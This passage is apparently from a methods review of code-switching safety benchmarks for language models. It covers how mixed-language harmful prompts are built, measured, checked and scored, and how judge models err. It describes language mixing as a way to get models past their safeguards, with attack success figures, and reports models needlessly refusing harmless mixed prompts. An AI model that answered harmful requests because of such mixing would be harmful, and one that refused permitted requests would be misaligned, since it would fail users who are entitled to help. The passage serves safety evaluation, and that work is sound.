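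Prompts with the same number of translated pieces can still contain different amounts of translated text. The Chinese translations of the content averaged 14.3 characters and those of the instruction 5.3, so translating the content replaces nearly three times as much text. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of a piece's role from the effect of its length.

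The fixed frame also has side effects. When both pieces are in Spanish, the sentence becomes "Escribe una carta to mi hermana", with an English "to" that a Spanish speaker has no reason to use. An article at the start of a piece also stays in English. And because the service translates each piece without the rest of the sentence, it can choose the wrong verb form. "Write a letter" might become "Escribir una carta", the infinitive used in recipes and to-do lists.

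Everything in this procedure except the marking and the translation follows fixed rules, and no language model writes any of the text. Google can update its translation service at any time, so rerunning the translations later may produce slightly different prompts. Zhou and colleagues published their labels and analysis code with the paper, but the full prompts are available only from them.

Ifebi and colleagues also kept an English frame in Minionese but chose what to translate differently. They asked GPT-5.4 to rewrite each harmful prompt as a harmless twin with the same structure and length, and human reviewers checked the results. A program then compared the two prompts word by word to find where they differed, and Google Translate translated only that part of the harmful prompt. For example, if the original were "Write a letter to my sister" and its twin were "Write a letter to my brother",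 only the last word would differ, and the Spanish version would be "Write a letter to my hermana".

This translates exactly the harmful part of the prompt, without anyone having to define which part is the instruction and which is the content. It also gives every mixed harmful prompt a mixed harmless partner. But how much of the prompt changes language depends on the choice of twin. If the twin were "Write a poem to my brother", the part that differs would run from "letter" to "sister", and the result would be closer to "Write a carta a mi hermana".

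In one of the paper's example pairs, the harmful prompt has "towards" where its harmless counterpart has "toward". That one-letter difference caused the preposition to be translated, although it has nothing to do with the harm. In the Japanese version of the same prompt, the translated words follow English order, with the verb before its object, whereas Japanese puts the object first. The verb then seems to describe the noun after it, which changes the meaning.

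Methods that depend on translation software also have a problem with scripts. Google Translate writes Hindi, one of the 18 languages, in its own script, so the letter request would become "Write a letter to my बहन". A person mixing Hindi and English would more likely type "behen". Minionese has prompts in converted scripts, but as a separate test in which the whole sentence is translated first.

The substitution is easy to repeat if the builder saves the twins along with the translations. The method changes nothing for English, which is one of the 18 languages, so the "code-switched" English prompts are the originals.

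### Imitating people who mix languages

None of the methods so far has a bilingual person write a mixed prompt. Akinode and colleagues came closest in TukaBench. For each language, fluent speakers wrote three examples, each with an English prompt, its full translation, and a mixed version as a bilingual person would naturally put it. AfriqueQwen-8B, the open model the team had used for Yorùbá translation, then followed these examples to write mixed versions of the 343 locally written prompts. Human annotators reviewed every result and corrected any that sounded wrong.

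They did this for six languages, for a total of 2,058 mixed prompts. They left out isiXhosa because they ran out of time for human review.

A Swahili–English version of the letter request could be "Andika letter kwa dada yangu", where the verb, word order and possessive are Swahili and only "letter" is English. The published Yorùbá sample likewise has Yorùbá grammar, with the English words "grade", "exam", "forge" and "result". In the component-swap study and Minionese, by contrast, the grammar is always English. Using the other language's grammar fits the preference of the native speakers who rated text for Winata and colleagues.

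Akinode and colleagues gained realism but gave up control over the mix. They didn't fix how many words should be in English or which ones, so both vary with the topic and the habits of whoever wrote the examples. Three examples are also a small sample of how a community talks. Natural mixing may also put particular kinds of words into English. If people usually say "exam" and "result" in English, a request about cheating will have its key terms in English, the language that safety training covers best, while a request about something people discuss in Yorùbá won't.

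The model's output is nearly repeatable. Anyone can keep a copy of AfriqueQwen-8B, and Akinode and colleagues used greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next piece of text instead of choosing at random. The annotators' corrections are not repeatable, since two other people would make different changes. As with CSRT, repeating the work exactly requires reusing the published prompts.

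### Measuring how mixed a prompt is

A number for the amount of mixing makes it easier to compare prompts from different methods. The usual one is the code-mixing index:

code-mixing index = 100 × (1 − words in the largest language ÷ words that belong to a language)

The index doesn't count names, numbers and punctuation, because they don't belong to a language. "Write una carta to my hermana" has six words, three English and three Spanish. The largest language's share is 3/6, so the index is 100 × (1 − 3/6) = 50. A sentence in one language scores 0. A sentence in two languages can score at most 50, because one of them always has at least half the words. Ten languages in equal shares would score 90.

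Winata and colleagues use a version that also counts switch points, the places where the language changes from one word to the next. They add the number of switch points to the number of words outside the sentence's most-used language, then divide by the total number of words. "Write una carta to my hermana" has three words in each language and three switch points, so it scores (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1.0.

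| Version of the request | Code-mixing index | Switch points | Index of Winata and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write una carta to my hermana | 50 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Escribe una carta to my sister | 50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Write a letter to mi hermana | 33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Andika letter kwa dada yangu | 20 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Write a letter to my hermana | 17 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Write 一封 lettera cho 내 dada | 83 | 5 | 1.67 |

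The top two sentences have the same code-mixing index, although one changes language three times and the other only once. The version with switch points gives them different scores, but it can exceed 1, so it can't be read as a share of the sentence. The two indices are easy to confuse because they have the same name. Winata and colleagues report 0.73 for Spanish–English text with English grammar and 0.48 with Spanish grammar, but these figures don't mean that 73% or 48% of the words were in the less-used language.

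The score also depends on what counts as a word. Chinese is written without spaces, and software might split 一封 (roughly "one" plus a counting word for letters) into two words. The six-language sentence would then have seven words, two of them Chinese, and its score would fall from 83 to 71. The score can also depend on which language a shared word is assigned to, such as "a", which is an article in English and a preposition in Spanish.

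Yoo and colleagues don't give a code-mixing index for CSRT, but their figures imply an upper limit. English makes up 20.9% of the tokens (roughly, words), and each of the other nine languages makes up between 7.5% and 10.4%. The largest language in any prompt has at least as many words as English, so its share must average at least about 21%, and the index can't average much more than 79. That limit is far above the maximum of 50 for two languages.

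GPT-4o was supposed to use ten languages in each prompt but used an average of 7.83, with a standard deviation of 2.19. Short requests must explain part of the shortfall, since a six-word sentence has room for six languages at most.

English has about twice the share of any other language, and names may account for part of the English share. GPT-4o labelled the words in the published samples and counted "San Francisco" as English. If Yoo and colleagues counted the whole dataset the same way, the true English share is lower than 20.9%.

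No version of the index records which words changed language. "Write a letter to my hermana" and "Write a carta to my sister" both score 17, though the Spanish word names the recipient in the first and the thing to be written in the second. Zhou and colleagues designed their study to measure this difference, and they recommend that evaluators report the language of each component as well as the amount of translated text.

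## Checking that the combined prompt still asks the same thing

Translation and mixing can change a request without anyone noticing. For example, translation software might turn "letter" in "Write a letter to my sister" into "letra" (a letter of the alphabet) instead of "carta". "Write a letra to my sister" has a different meaning, so a model's answer is poor evidence of how it treats the original. A mixed prompt can also keep its meaning but be a sentence nobody would write, such as "Write 一封 lettera cho 内 dada".

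Test builders therefore have to check both intent (whether the mixed prompt still asks for what the seed prompt asked for) and naturalness (whether people who speak the languages might really put it that way). A prompt can pass one check and fail the other. For their CodeMixQA benchmark, Winata and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mix French into questions while keeping English grammar. French speakers rated the results 1.09 out of 5 for naturalness but 4.89 for accuracy, so the questions kept their meaning but sounded garbled.

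### Who can check a prompt

In the component-swap study, a simple program first checked that every translated piece had gone into the sentence exactly once, that the Chinese pieces contained Chinese characters, and that the English version was unchanged. It rejected one of the 3,355 prompts.

Zhou and colleagues then had Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, judge whether each prompt kept the intent of the English original and rate its naturalness from 1 to 5. A judge model is quick and can read every language in the test. But this one was also the main judge of the answers, so its mistakes could affect both which prompts entered the test and how the answers scored. Zhou and colleagues had people check a sample of its labels on answers, but not its verdicts on prompts.

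Back-translation (turning a prompt back into English, as Marx and Dunaiski did to filter theirs) needs no judge. It does need a measure of similarity, and the one in the component-swap study counts characters:

similarity = 2 × characters that match ÷ total characters in both texts

If the original prompt is "Write a letter to my sister", this formula gives "Write a letter to my mother" a score of 0.89 and "Write my sister a letter", which means the same as the original, only 0.59. Zhou and colleagues treated the score as a diagnostic and removed no prompts because of it, which seems right. Back-translation can also hide a mistake, since software that turned "letter" into "letra" may well turn it back into "letter".

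The check works better when a person reads the result. For TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues had native speakers correct the translations and list every error they found, including mistranslations, untranslated words, awkward phrasing, and content that the software had dropped or invented. In each language, two people corrected the same 50 prompts so that the team could compare their work. One team member then read English back-translations of the adapted prompts to see whether the new names and places had survived.

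Almost nobody can check a ten-language prompt this way, because it requires reading all ten languages. The best substitute is a word-by-word translation, which Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o write for six sample prompts. These translations are enough to show an English reader that some requests changed. One of the English prompts asks how to get a poison and adds that the user is suicidal. In the mixed version, the second sentence only repeats that the user wants the item. A good answer to the English prompt would address the danger to the user, but the mixed prompt leaves out the information needed to recognize it.

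A change in meaning also distorts the scoring. Zhou and colleagues, for example, show the judge the English original, so it can score an answer against a prompt the model never received. Yoo and colleagues had a person check the judge's labels for 120 answers, but they describe no similar check of the prompts.

### What the checks removed from the component-swap study

Of the 300 harmful requests, 245 had an agreed instruction and content. Zhou and colleagues kept one of these only if all nine of its versions passed the automatic checks, so every comparison between versions covers the same requests. But a single failed version was enough to exclude a request. This removed another 55 requests, leaving 190.

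| Group | Sampled | Pieces agreed | Passed all checks | Share of the set, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 45 | 28 | 0 | 15% → 0% |
| Chemical and biological | 20 | 17 | 3 | 7% → 2% |
| Misinformation | 34 | 25 | 20 | 11% → 11% |
| General illegal activity | 48 | 42 | 40 | 16% → 21% |
| Cybercrime | 48 | 40 | 39 | 16% → 21% |
| Harassment | 21 | 20 | 20 | 7% → 11% |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 13 | 12 | 5% → 6% |
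| AdvBench (all topics) | 69 | 60 | 56 | 23% → 29% |
| Total | 300 | 245 | 190 | |

The copyright requests disappeared because the judge marked 207 of their 252 versions as having lost the original intent. But it also marked 24 of the 28 English versions that way, and those were identical to the originals. An unchanged prompt can't have lost its intent, so the judge must have been responding to something else, perhaps rating whether the request was harmful, since many people wouldn't consider a copyright request harmful. Across all harmful requests, the judge rejected more unchanged English prompts (24) than prompts with both pieces in Chinese (17).

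Outside copyright, the judge marked only 12 of 1,953 prompts as having lost their original intent. Either translating short pieces almost never changes what a request asks for, or the judge is lenient. Telling which would require human verdicts on the same prompts.

The chemical and biological requests failed for a different reason. The judge sometimes returned an empty reply, and Zhou and colleagues excluded translated prompts that had no verdict. The 14 chemical and biological requests that dropped out account for 105 of the 117 missing verdicts. Because the empty replies cluster in one dangerous subject, they seem to come from a safety filter on the judge model. If so, the judge's safety training partly determined which dangers the test could cover.

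These two groups make up 42 of the 55 requests lost at this stage, and the evidence suggests that the judge caused both sets of losses, not the mixing. Zhou and colleagues say that the losses changed the population their results describe. Their design still produced useful evidence, because the unchanged English prompts served as a control that exposed the bad copyright verdicts. Any test builder can include the same control. When the judge returns an empty reply, it would also help to send the prompt to a different judge or a human reader, since a missing verdict isn't a sign that the prompt is bad.

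The balance of harm categories matters because models handle some harms more safely than others. On the mixed-language prompts of Yoo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the hate-speech requests and 32.1% of those about violent crime. Compared with English, mixing languages raised the unsafe rate by 15 points for requests involving bias but only 6 for non-violent crime. Losing a whole category from the test set can therefore change both a model's average and the estimated effect of mixing.

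### A strict threshold for naturalness

Zhou and colleagues removed a prompt for unnaturalness only if the judge gave it the lowest rating, 1, defined as "not interpretable as a sentence". This excluded 21 prompts, five of which were in unchanged English.

A builder might prefer a higher threshold, such as at least 3 out of 5. Zhou and colleagues report that this keeps 95% of the prompts in a configuration where both pieces are in the same language, but only 44% in one that switches languages. Out of 100 requests, at most 44 would then remain in both versions, and they would be the ones where the switch happened to sound smooth.

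Removing awkward prompts can hide the effect the test is meant to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of the natural mixed prompts and 20% of the awkward ones. With 44% of the prompts natural and 56% awkward, the true rate for all of them is 0.44 × 10 + 0.56 × 20 = 15.6%, but the filtered set would give 10%. If awkward prompts mostly confused the model instead, so that it gave fewer unsafe answers, the filtered set would give a rate that was too high. After discarding the awkward prompts, the builder can't tell which has happened. It is safer to remove only unreadable prompts, keep the ratings for the rest, and report results separately for natural and awkward ones.

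The low figure for switched prompts may also reflect the judge's preferences. Bilingual people don't find text unnatural just because it mixes languages. The Hindi speaker who rated questions for Winata and colleagues gave the mixed questions built on Hindi grammar 4.93 out of 5.

### Does naturalness matter?

Yoo and colleagues suggest that code-switching is too irregular for naturalness to matter. If so, bilingual speakers wouldn't consistently prefer one way of mixing languages over another. CodeMixQA is a good test of this because its raters didn't know how GPT-5.2 had made each version of a question. The averages below cover 16 variants because four of the 12 languages appear in two scripts. The last column shows 11 models' average score out of 100 on the questions.

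| How GPT-5.2 mixed the languages | Naturalness (1–5) | Accuracy (1–5) | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 3.53 | 4.27 | 14.51 |
| Wherever it sounds natural | 3.68 | 4.22 | 14.58 |
| English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 | 14.94 |
| The other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 | 14.42 |
| No mixing (English) | – | – | 16.89 |

In all 16 variants, the raters found the questions more natural with the other language's grammar than with English grammar. Most languages had only one rater, so any single score is unreliable, but one person's taste can't explain a preference found in 12 languages. The amount of mixing doesn't explain it either, at least in Bengali, where both versions scored 0.60 on the mixing index of Winata and colleagues, yet the rater gave 4.58 to the one with Bengali grammar and 2.85 to the one with English grammar.

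The raters' comments also suggest that mixing follows rules. In Spanish, questions sounded wrong when a clause mixed the two grammars, as in "In which año did", but fine when one language supplied the whole structure, even if that language was English. In Korean, switches inside a fixed compound, such as "patch 노트" for "patch note", stood out. The word-level mixing in CSRT breaks both patterns very often.

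Winata and colleagues present this as a trade-off because models scored highest on the version that people found least natural, but the result for models is much weaker than the result for people. Model scores on the two grammars differ by only half a point, and nearly all of that gap comes from two of the 11 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. For the other nine, the average gap is under 0.1 points. So a builder probably loses little by choosing the grammar that speakers prefer.

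CodeMixQA contains only harmless factual questions, so it can't show whether natural prompts draw more or fewer unsafe answers. But one of its findings is relevant to safety tests. The Hindi rater noticed that many mixed questions were more polished than the English originals, and Yoo and colleagues suspected the same of their model translations.

### What a ten-language sentence can show

A harmful answer to a ten-language sentence is a real failure of the model's safeguards, however odd the sentence is. But we can't infer from it how often a Swahili–English speaker typing normally would get a harmful answer, be misunderstood or be wrongly refused. Yoo and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as covering realistic use, because in a side experiment that varied the number of languages, prompts mixing just two also drew more unsafe answers than prompts in one language. They point out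 that people commonly mix Mandarin, Vietnamese or Indonesian with English.

But only nine of the experiment's 45 language pairs include English. Most of the others are pairs that few communities mix, such as Italian–Javanese or Korean–Swahili. Indonesian isn't among the ten languages. Yoo and colleagues report results by the number of languages, not by pair, so the average is very weak evidence about Mandarin–English or Vietnamese–English.

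TukaBench's mixed prompts are closer to how real users write, because people corrected them until they sounded natural. For each of the six models in its main code-switching results, the mixed prompts drew fewer unsafe answers on average than the same requests written entirely in an African language, by 0.9 to 7.9 points. These averages include isiXhosa, which Akinode and colleagues left out of the human review, so the isiXhosa figures may come from uncorrected text. Without isiXhosa, the unsafe-answer rate is still lower with mixed prompts for five of the six models, and less than a point higher for the other.

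The ten-language prompts had the opposite effect. Five of the six models that Yoo and colleagues tested gave more unsafe answers to them than to the same requests in plain Javanese, the low-resource language in the comparison. Naturalness may not explain the difference between the two studies, because their models are about two years apart and TukaBench mixes in far more English. But the contrast is a good reason not to use results from ten-language sentences to estimate the risk for people who mix two languages every day.

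## Scoring the answers

After sending the prompts, a test builder has to label every answer. Researchers use different labeling methods, and the same answers can make a model look steady or much more dangerous depending on the method.

### Separate scores or a single label

For CSRT, Yoo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the mixed prompt, its English translation and the answer. They asked it for separate scores between 0 and 1 for attack success (whether the answer breaks ethical, legal or safety guidelines), refusal and comprehension, then converted each score to yes or no using a threshold of 0.5. For comprehension, a refusal or a request for more detail counted as relevant, but repeating the prompt or remarking on its languages did not.

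Refusal and safety are scored separately, so an answer can be both a refusal and unsafe. Llama 3 (8B) refused 45.1% of the mixed prompts and gave unsafe answers to 33.6%, and 19.7% of its answers were both. By subtraction, 25.4% were only refusals, 13.9% were only unsafe and 41.0% were neither. More than half of the unsafe answers therefore included a refusal. Counting every answer with a refusal as safe would lower the reported unsafe rate from 33.6% to 13.9%.

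Llama 3 gave irrelevant answers to only 21.9% of the prompts, so misunderstandings don't explain all of the 41.0% either. At least 19% of its answers were relevant but neither refusals nor harmful. Some of these may have been requests for more detail.

GPT-4o refused 99.2% of the English prompts but also gave unsafe answers to 13.7%, so at least 12.8% of its answers were labelled both as refusals and as unsafe. That is 94% of the unsafe answers. Either GPT-4o refused and then complied in nearly all of its unsafe answers, or the judge scored some plain refusals as unsafe. Mislabelling seems more likely, because Deng and colleagues found unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the same English prompts from both ChatGPT and GPT-4. If so, CSRT's English baseline is too high, and mixing languages raised the unsafe rate by more than the published figures suggest. The same mistake would add less to the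 mixed-language rate, since models refused far fewer of those prompts.

In TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues gave each answer one of three labels: "jailbroken" (it fulfils the harmful request), "refused" or "deflected". The shares add up to 100%, so when one falls, at least one other must rise. An answer that refuses and then complies also gets only one label, but the judge's instructions include no rule for choosing it.

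### One model under different counting rules

GPT-3.5's results illustrate how deflections affect a result. The table gives its answers to Akinode and colleagues' harmful prompts in English and averaged across six African languages. The bottom two rows count the same answers again using other studies' rules.

| GPT-3.5's answers | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 39.9% | 38.1% |
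| Refused | 56.3% | 17.8% |
| Deflected | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| Attack success, if everything except a refusal counts | 43.7% | 82.2% |
| Refusal rate, if deflections count as refusals | 60.1% | 61.9% |

Outside English, GPT-3.5 replaced most of its refusals with answers that missed the point. Its refusal rate therefore fell sharply while its unsafe rate stayed about the same, so either rate alone would be misleading.

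The fourth row follows Minionese. Ifebi and colleagues translate each answer back into English and have WildGuard, a safety classifier, label it. They count an answer as a successful attack unless WildGuard labels it a refusal. They discard incoherent answers first, but their filter checks only the language, the length and whether the characters are valid, so a fluent reply to the wrong question passes. By this count, attacks on Llama 3.1 (8B) succeeded with 100% of the harmful prompts in Yorùbá and 82% of those mixing Yorùbá into English. Both figures probably include many answers in which the model misunderstood the prompt.

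The bottom row follows Zhou and colleagues' component-swap study, which counted an answer as a refusal if it declined, deflected or gave a safety warning instead of the requested content. If their judge treated every misunderstanding as a deflection, which it may not have, a model that stopped understanding its users would look as cautious as before.

### When the model misunderstands

A deflection doesn't show what a model would do if it understood the request. xAI's Grok 3 deflected 50.2% of the locally written Amharic prompts in TukaBench and gave unsafe answers to 13.1%. The later Grok 4.3 deflected 27.4% and gave unsafe answers to 18.4%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that better comprehension turned some deflections into harmful answers.

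Better comprehension seems to have made Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refuse more often. Akinode and colleagues compared prompts written entirely in an African language with versions that mixed in English. With the mixed versions, Haiku's deflections fell from 29.4% to 14.0% and its unsafe answers from 29.7% to 21.8%, so its refusals rose from 40.9% to 64.2%. If a test reported only refusals, the whole rise would look like greater caution, though much of it probably came from Haiku understanding the request.

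Testers can also check comprehension without relying on the answers. In the component-swap study, Zhou and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify what each prompt requested. It recovered both the instruction and the content in 70.4% of 2,693 prompts. This check also covers prompts that the model would refuse. CSRT's comprehension score is less useful for those prompts, because a model might refuse after recognizing one alarming word in a sentence it can't otherwise follow.

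Zhou and colleagues then repeated their main comparison using only requests that Gemini had understood in both versions. Across all requests, Gemini's refusal rate was 5.3 points higher when the instruction was translated than when the harmful content was. Among the understood requests, the gap was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the difference. But the choice of which part to translate also affects whether the model understands the prompt, so dropping the misunderstood prompts leaves a different group of requests. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the result only as a side check.

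### Checking the judge against people

A judge model can get any of these labels wrong, so researchers compare a sample of them with human labels. Three of the studies made this comparison separately for refusals and unsafe content.

| Study | Answers | Checked by | Agreement on refusal | Agreement on unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues, CSRT | 120 | One author | 86.1 | 90.4 |
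| Zhou and colleagues, surface-form study | 185 | One annotator | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Zhou and colleagues, component-swap study, two judges | 185 | Two annotators | 0.92 and 0.95 | 0.78 and 0.76 |

The figures below 1 are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because unsafe answers are rare. In the component-swap study, the main judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed with the human labels on unsafe content for 178 of 185 answers (96.2%). People labelled 15 answers unsafe, and the judge labelled 20 unsafe. Two labellers who assigned the same numbers of unsafe labels at random would agree on 82.8% of the answers on average. Kappa is therefore (0.962 − 0.828) ÷ (1 − 0.828) = 0.78.

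The CSRT figures are harder to interpret. Yoo and colleagues call them correlations but don't name the statistic. They can't all be percentages of 120 answers, because at least one falls between 90.0% (108 matches) and 90.8% (109 matches). The author who checked the labels looked only at answers to mixed prompts, so the check can't show whether the judge mislabelled English refusals. It suggests that GPT-4o was a much better judge than Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which scored 61.0 on unsafe content.

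The component-swap audit was more careful. Zhou and colleagues drew five or six answers from every combination of model and prompt version, and hid the model, the version and the judges' labels from the two annotators. The annotators agreed on refusal for 183 of 185 answers, and on unsafe content for 182 of the 183 where neither was uncertain. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with them almost as closely on refusal. On unsafe content, it flagged six answers they considered safe and missed one they considered unsafe. Because so few answers were unsafe, its true kappa with the annotators could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.91.

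Zhou and colleagues chose refusal as their main measure, partly because judges in a pilot agreed on it more often than on harmfulness. But refusals can fall without the model giving more harmful answers, as happened with GPT-3.5, so a test still needs harmfulness labels, even though they are less reliable.

Mixing languages may also make answers harder for the judge to score. In the surface-form study, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a kappa for unsafe content of 0.92 on English answers, 0.82 on Chinese ones and 0.81 on code-switched ones. Zhou and colleagues describe this agreement as stable. The drop could be chance, since there were only 55 code-switched answers, but a real drop can't be ruled out yet.

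### Judges in low-resource languages

TukaBench has the largest human check, and the agreement there is much lower. Akinode and colleagues took the answers of five models to the same 50 harmful prompts in six African languages, 1,500 answers in total. Three native speakers labelled each one, and the majority label became the reference. GPT-4.1, the main judge, chose the same label as the majority in this share of cases:

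| Language | GPT-4.1 agreed with people |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% |
| Yorùbá | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 57.0% |

These are raw percentages with three possible labels, so they aren't comparable with the kappas above. Even so, a judge whose labels differ from people's on about four in ten answers is too unreliable to show small differences between models in Igbo or Amharic.

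Some answers were also hard for people to label. The three annotators each chose a different label for 85 answers, 36 of them in Amharic, and Akinode and colleagues left these out of the agreement figures. The annotators saw the English version of each prompt, while the judge saw only the African-language version. Showing the judge the English version too, as the CSRT and component-swap teams did, might help.

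Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, agreed with people more often than GPT-4.1 did in every language except Swahili, but their average agreement was still only 69.5% and 68.2%, compared with 65.1% for GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 also seems to have missed many unsafe answers. People labelled 32.7% of the 1,500 answers as jailbroken. On the full set of harmful prompts, GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 18.4% as jailbroken for the same five models and languages. The largest relative gap is for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 25.7% by human labels and 9.3% by GPT-4.1's. The 50 prompts could be harder than the rest, but even GPT-4.1's highest average for GPT-5.2 across the three prompt sets, on the locally written prompts, is only about half the human rate. TukaBench's unsafe rates in African languages are therefore probably too low.

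### Changing the judge

Two judges can disagree about how much detail makes an answer dangerous. In the pilot for the component-swap study, Zhou and colleagues had two models label the same 2,376 Gemini answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 6.4% unsafe, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash labelled 17.4% unsafe. Qwen flagged nearly every answer that Haiku did, plus 266 more. On 53 answers where Haiku disagreed with a third judge, GPT-4o, Qwen agreed with GPT-4o 42 times.

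Changing the judge affected comparisons between prompts much less than it affected the unsafe rates themselves. Translating the harmful content raised the share of unsafe requests by 11.5 percentage points according to Haiku and 9.9 according to Qwen. A reported unsafe rate therefore means little without the judge's name, but the difference between English and mixed prompts is more trustworthy if the same judge labelled both.

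Two judges can also report similar rates while disagreeing about which answers are unsafe. In the surface-form study, one of the judges, Claude or GPT-4o, labelled 21 of 250 answers unsafe and the other labelled 19, but they disagreed on 12, so only 14 answers were labelled unsafe by both. Both judges are still far better than searching for keywords, which labelled less than 1% of the study's answers unsafe, while Claude's averages were between 8% and 13%.

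Judge models may favour their own output, so using a judge from the same company as the tested model is a further concern. GPT-4o wrote the CSRT prompts, labelled the answers and was one of the tested models. Akinode and colleagues likewise used GPT-4.1 to label answers from OpenAI models. In both of their studies, Zhou and colleagues chose a main judge from a company whose models they weren't testing. However, the second judge in their surface-form study, GPT-4o, was also one of the tested models.

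TukaBench's human labels allow a rough test of whether GPT-4.1 favours OpenAI's models. If GPT-4.1 were worse at judging those models, Gemini 3.5 should have its largest advantage on their answers. Gemini's agreement with people was 9.1 points higher than GPT-4.1's on GPT-4o's answers, but only 1.3 points higher on GPT-5.2's. On the Grok and DeepSeek answers, it was between 2.1 and 4.9 points higher. These results show no clear favouritism, though agreement rates can't show whether a judge's mistakes are biased towards a model.

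### Empty and cut-off answers

An empty answer contains neither harm nor a refusal. In the component-swap study, Gemini returned 18 empty answers, ten of them in the main comparison. Counting those ten as non-refusals inflated the gaps between prompt versions by 1.0 and 1.5 points, which is a lot when the gaps are only about 5 points. Each version had only 190 requests, so two or three answers can cause a shift this large.

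Counting empty answers as refusals could overstate how often a model refuses, since a technical failure or an external filter may have caused them. Zhou and colleagues treated empty answers as missing and dropped the affected requests from the comparison. They also left a label missing when the judge's reply was unreadable.

Automatic filters for broken answers can also remove good ones. Ifebi and colleagues discard any answer shorter than 20 characters, but a complete refusal in Chinese, such as 我无法帮助你 ("I can't help you"), can be six characters long. They report that almost all answers passed, so the filter probably had little effect in Minionese.

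A length limit can cut an answer off before the harmful details, leaving the judge only a safe introduction to score. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), Zhou and colleagues found that 10.0% of Gemini's answers were incomplete, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between prompt versions. That variation could easily be mistaken for an effect of language. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share of incomplete answers to 0.8%.

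The surface-form study limited output to only 256 tokens, and Minionese limited it to 512. Zhou and colleagues expect their limit to have lowered the unsafe rate slightly. The effect may be larger, because they too tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fixed limit also cuts answers off sooner in some scripts, such as Amharic, which models split into many more tokens than Latin text. Models that write out their reasoning first can use up the limit before they start to answer, so Akinode and colleagues allowed those models 2,000 tokens.

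### Why harmless prompts belong in the set

JailbreakBench's harmless prompts help to catch models that refuse too much, and a mixed-language test needs mixed ones for the same reason. Take the question "How do I kill las malas hierbas in my garden?", which is about weeds. A model that recognizes "kill" but not the Spanish might refuse it. To measure this, the builder mixes harmless prompts in the same way as the harmful ones and calculates:

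needless refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts sent

The test also needs the English versions of the harmless prompts. Without them, a refusal caused by the language mixing looks the same as one caused by the topic.

None of the five main studies reports a clear needless refusal rate for mixed prompts. The closest is the surface-form study by Zhou and colleagues, which used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public collection of safe requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For 6% to 18% of these prompts, depending on the model, the model answered the original wording but refused at least one of four rewordings. That is similar to the 5% to 13% of harmful prompts whose responses became unsafe after rewording. But the harmless figure combines results for the Chinese–English mix with those for a paraphrase, a full translation and an indirect question. The study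 also counted deflections as refusals, so some of the models may have misunderstood the prompts.

The component-swap study included 50 harmless XSTest requests. Whether the instruction or the content was in the other language made no detectable difference to refusals, with estimates from −8.0 to +6.0 percentage points. With only 50 requests, each one changes the refusal rate by 2 points, so the study could miss a moderate effect. It also compared two mixed versions with each other, so it can't show whether models refuse mixed prompts more often than English ones.

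Yoo and colleagues tested models on 300 harmless general-knowledge questions that mixed languages. The models gave relevant answers to 78–88% of them, compared with 95–99% in English. But the study's comprehension score counts a refusal as relevant, so a model could refuse a harmless question and still get full marks.

TukaBench's harmless prompts are in English or an African language, never mixed. Averaged over eight models, the results are:

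| Answers to harmless prompts | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 39.6% | 32.5% |
| Refused | 47.8% | 39.6% |
| Deflected | 12.6% | 27.9% |

Users of African languages got fewer useful answers even though the models refused them less often. The very high refusal rates may partly come from the judge. Its published instructions describe the prompt as a harmful request and define compliance as producing harmful content, so a helpful answer to a harmless question fits that definition poorly. Akinode and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels only on harmful prompts.

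Minionese's attack success rate covers only the harmful prompts, but Ifebi and colleagues applied the same mixing to all 385 harmless twins. Anyone with the set could get a better measurement by comparing refusals of each twin in English and in mixed form.

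## Finding out whether the mixing itself causes the unsafe answers

GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to about 14% of Yoo and colleagues' English prompts and 26% of their mixed-language ones. Mixing may not have caused the whole increase, because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. The mixed prompts contain foreign words, which might weaken a model's safeguards even if the whole prompt were in one language. The translations may have changed the requests. The mixed sentences are also very odd, and a model might respond less safely to any odd sentence, even in English. With a few hundred prompts, part of the gap could also be due to chance.

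Test builders deal with these possibilities by adding control conditions, which are versions of the same requests that share only some features of the mixed prompts.

| Other explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The foreign language alone | Mixed prompts against the same requests written entirely in each language of the mix |
| Poor translation | Mixed prompts made from good translations against ones made from bad translations |
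| Unusual wording of any kind | Mixed prompts against equally unusual English rewordings |
| Chance | Repeated runs of the same prompts, and enough prompts for the size of the gap |

### Mixed prompts against plain translations

The experiment on CSRT includes some of these controls. The results for GPT-4o in 2024 were:

| Version of the 315 requests | Unsafe answers | Points above English |
|---|---|---|
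| English | 13.65% | – |
| Chinese | 18.10% | 4.5 |
| Korean | 19.37% | 5.7 |
| Javanese | 21.02% | 7.4 |
| Mixed at sentence level | 22.08% | 8.4 |
| Mixed at word level | 26.03% | 12.4 |

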